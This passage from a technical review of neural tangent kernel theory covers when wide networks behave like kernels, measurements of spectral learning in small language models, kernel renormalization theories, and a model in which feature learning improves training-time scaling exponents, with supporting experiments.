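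They then widened the networks while keeping a small training set fixed. The relative growth of the trace began to shrink at a width of about 500 on the two MNIST-like datasets and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Beyond that point it fell roughly as the width to the power −0.8 for the shallower networks and −0.7 for the deeper ones. They interpret this as a transition towards kernel behaviour, and note that the feed-forward layers of the language model Mistral-7B have 14,336 units.

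We can infer little about language models from that comparison. The equivalence between a network and its kernel requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, so a network that behaves like a kernel on a small dataset may not do so on a large one. The crossover from kernel behaviour to feature learning also depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width. The maximal-update parametrisation scales them so that the strength of feature learning stays constant as the network gets wider.

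*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* finds that a finite network's kernel diverges from its infinite-width limit when the network is trained on a classification loss, unlike in regression. Language models train on a classification loss, since they assign probabilities to possible next tokens at each step.

### Evidence from language models

Computing a language model's tangent kernel directly is too expensive. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a way to measure which part of its spectrum the model is currently learning from. In a small step of gradient descent, the loss falls by the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. They write that squared length as a product of three factors: the squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, the trace of the tangent kernel, and a "spectral position",

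Σ g_i p_i.

Here p_i is the share of the trace in eigenvalue i, and g_i is the share of the loss gradient that points along eigenvector i. Suppose the kernel has two eigenvectors, with 90% and 10% of the trace. If all the remaining error lies along the first, the position is 0.9. Once the model has learned that part, the position drops to 0.1. The first two factors and the squared length can be computed from the gradients of individual examples, so dividing the squared length by those factors gives the position without constructing the kernel. The measurement less than doubles the compute needed for training.

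They trained small models with the Llama 2 architecture on SimpleStories, a dataset of short, simple texts. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, and it fell further in larger models, which also reached lower losses. This is the order of learning that spectral bias predicts. The trace also grew, offsetting roughly one order of magnitude of the fall. When they froze all layers except the last at random values, the trace stayed constant, as it must when the kernel is fixed.

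These language models therefore learn from large eigenvalues first, as a kernel student does, but the kernel changes as they learn. The experiment did not include a kernel student trained on the same text, so there is no kernel exponent to compare with the language models'.

### Where the kernel curve stays close

For a wide enough network, the kernel's learning curve is provably accurate. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* reviews a theorem on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on the squared error with very small steps. For any tolerance, there is a width beyond which, with high probability, the network's predictions stay within that tolerance of the kernel's at every input throughout training. The test errors then agree to within the same tolerance. The theorem guarantees that such a width exists, but the width of a practical network is usually much smaller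 than the number of training examples.

The kernel also does relatively well on small datasets. At the smallest training sizes, the network of Vyas and colleagues did not outperform the infinite-width kernel on dogs and horses, though it did on SVHN. In the experiments of the previous section, a wide convolutional network also stayed close to its kernel on small CIFAR-10 training sets, and fully connected networks in the feature regime did worse than their kernels.

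Vyas and colleagues compared each network only with its own tangent kernel, so their results don't show whether another fixed kernel, designed for images, could match the network's exponent.

### Rescaled kernels

Several theories keep the Gaussian process formula for the prediction but let the data determine the kernel. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) show that some infinitely wide networks in the feature-learning regime are still kernel machines. The kernel solves equations that involve the labels, so the prediction is no longer linear in the labels. On benchmark datasets, these kernels had lower test loss than the corresponding lazy kernels.

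Another group of theories concerns Bayesian neural networks whose width is comparable to n. For a network with one hidden layer, the infinite-width kernel at two inputs is the average product of a hidden unit's outputs at those inputs. When the width is proportional to n, *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) multiplies this kernel by a number Q, which optimises a data-dependent function called the effective action. The paper then computes the test loss from the rescaled kernel.

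Multiplying a kernel by Q has a limited effect, because

Q k_S(x)ᵀ (Q K_S + σ²I)⁻¹ y = k_S(x)ᵀ (K_S + (σ²/Q)I)⁻¹ y.

The average prediction is therefore that of the original kernel with its ridge divided by Q. Without a ridge, Q does not affect the average prediction, but it does affect the spread of the Bayesian network's predictions, so it can change the test loss. However, a network of this kind cannot use Q to learn that some inputs matter more than others.

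Convolutional networks gain more from finite width. Their kernel is a sum of terms K_ij, each comparing patch i of one image with patch j of another. According to *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023), at finite width each term gets its own data-dependent weight Q_ij, so the network can give more weight to the patches that help predict the label. In the architectures studied there, networks with and without shared weights have the same kernel at infinite width and differ only in which Q_ij they can adjust at finite width.

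Pacelli and Rotondo (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extend the approach to deeper networks, with at most one such number per layer if the network is fully connected. They tested the theory against networks sampled from the Bayesian posterior, with around ten layers and around a thousand training examples from standard datasets. The two agreed very well overall, with two distinct kinds of systematic deviation. A thousand examples is a small test, since the gap between the image networks of Vyas and colleagues and their kernels widened over training sets of up to 64,000.

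### Kernels that change shape

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes kernel rescaling, which changes the kernel's overall size, from kernel adaptation, which strengthens particular directions that depend on the data. Adaptation has the same effect on the average output as rescaling in linear networks, but not in deep nonlinear ones. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that its theory correctly predicts how the kernel aligns with the target, which the rescaling theories do not capture.

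*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) compares its method with the self-consistent method of Ringel and co-authors. A finite network's hidden-layer kernel varies between draws from the posterior. Ringel and co-authors expand around an average kernel, which must be consistent with the distribution it helps to define. They keep corrections proportional to the fluctuations around that average and drop smaller ones. Without the corrections they keep, the calculation would give the ordinary Gaussian process with no feature learning. The sparse-parity theory of Göring and colleagues is related, and its equations also reduce to kernel ridge regression at infinite width.

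### A kernel that grows during training

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, asked when a changing kernel improves an exponent. They start from the infinite-width tangent kernel, whose eigenvalues λ_i fall as i^(−b), and a target whose squared coefficients v_i² fall as i^(−a). Let

r = (a − 1)/b.

The target lies in the kernel's RKHS if r is above 1 and outside it if r is below 1. A draw from the matched Gaussian process has a = b, so its r is 1 − 1/b.

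The model is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the kernel's modes. Training changes both the output weights and the features. A parameter γ sets how fast the features change, and the kernel is fixed when γ = 0. Each training step uses fresh examples. The exponent describes how the error falls with training time t, not with n.

With a fixed kernel, the unlearned part of mode i shrinks as exp(−λ_i t). By time t the network has learned the modes with λ_i t > 1, which are roughly the first t^(1/b) modes. The target's weight on the remaining modes is of order t^(−r).

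When the features also train, the kernel grows. A network with one weight per layer, f(x) = uwx, shows why. Its tangent kernel is (u² + w²)xx', so the kernel gets larger as u and w increase to fit the labels, and each further step changes the output more. In the full model, the kernel develops a new component along the target, and all its eigenvalues grow by a common factor M(t). The common factor matters most for the exponent. Up to constants, two equations determine it:

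M(t) = 1 + γ ∫₀ᵗ B(s) ds,

B(t) = Σ v_i² exp(−λ_i ∫₀ᵗ M(s) ds).

B measures the overlap between the target and the part of it the network has not yet learned. While this overlap is large, the kernel grows, and a larger kernel makes the overlap shrink faster.

To solve the equations, suppose that B falls as t^(−χ) with χ below 1. Then M grows as t^(1−χ), and its integral grows as t^(2−χ). This integral takes the place of t in the fixed-kernel calculation, so B falls as t^(−r(2−χ)). The two powers must agree:

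χ = r(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2r/(1 + r).

This solution is consistent only if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the integral of B stays finite, M levels off at a constant, and the exponent is r, as for the fixed kernel. With the original kernel, the integral of B over all time is Σ v_i²/λ_i, the squared RKHS norm of the target, so the kernel can grow without limit exactly when the target is outside the RKHS.

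| r | Exponent, fixed kernel | Exponent, changing kernel | Training time to halve the error, fixed kernel | Training time to halve the error, changing kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.14 | 10,000 times as long | 140 times as long |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 10 times as long | 4.5 times as long |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 times as long | 1.6 times as long |

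Feature learning thus nearly doubles the exponent for the hardest targets but doesn't change it for easy ones, although it can still lower their error by a constant factor. The new exponent applies only after a time of order γ^(−1/(1−χ)), which is about 1,000 in the model's units for r = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

Since χ increases with r, the theory also predicts that if one architecture's kernel learns a task faster than another's, that architecture will still learn it faster when both learn features. If so, one could use kernels to compare architectures with little compute, even when the kernels' exponents are wrong. Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs more testing.

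In this model, feature learning on a fixed dataset shortens training but does not change how fast the error falls with the number of examples. When the network trains to convergence on a fixed set of n examples, the error falls as n to the power −β with or without feature learning, where β = min(a − 1, 2b) is the ridgeless exponent from the eigenvalue formula. The model therefore does not account for the gap that Vyas and colleagues measured, possibly because its features are always linear combinations of the initial ones, while real networks can learn features outside that set.

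### Testing the predicted exponents

Bordelon and colleagues first tested the training-time exponent on functions of an angle on the circle. They controlled b through the activation function, which changes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay, and a through the target's Fourier coefficients. The students were fully connected networks with four layers of up to 512 units. The measured curves agreed with the predictions for r both below and above 1.

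They then trained convolutional networks on synthetic versions of two image datasets, large enough that no image repeated. On a million MNIST-like digits, the initial kernel gave r = 0.3, and the network followed the improved exponent. On CIFAR-5m, the kernel's spectrum gave b ≈ 2 and r ≈ 0.075. The network at first improved at about the predicted rate, then faster, so feature learning in real networks can help more than this model predicts.

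They also trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word on C4, a large web-text dataset. To obtain the fixed-kernel exponent r, they kept the features nearly frozen and fitted a power law to the loss between one million and three billion tokens. They then compared an early approximation of the theory, r(2 − r), with a run in which the features changed. The prediction fitted reasonably well early in training, when the loss fell with roughly twice the exponent of the nearly frozen network. This test is only preliminary because the theory assumes squared error, while the transformer minimised cross-entropy loss.

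All these networks are small by 2026 standards, and the two language experiments measure how models change over training, not how a kernel's β compares with a language model's. Theoretical work on transformers has not answered this question either. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives upper bounds on a transformer's scaling exponents in the lazy regime, and cites Vyas and colleagues' findings as a reason for stating that restriction explicitly.
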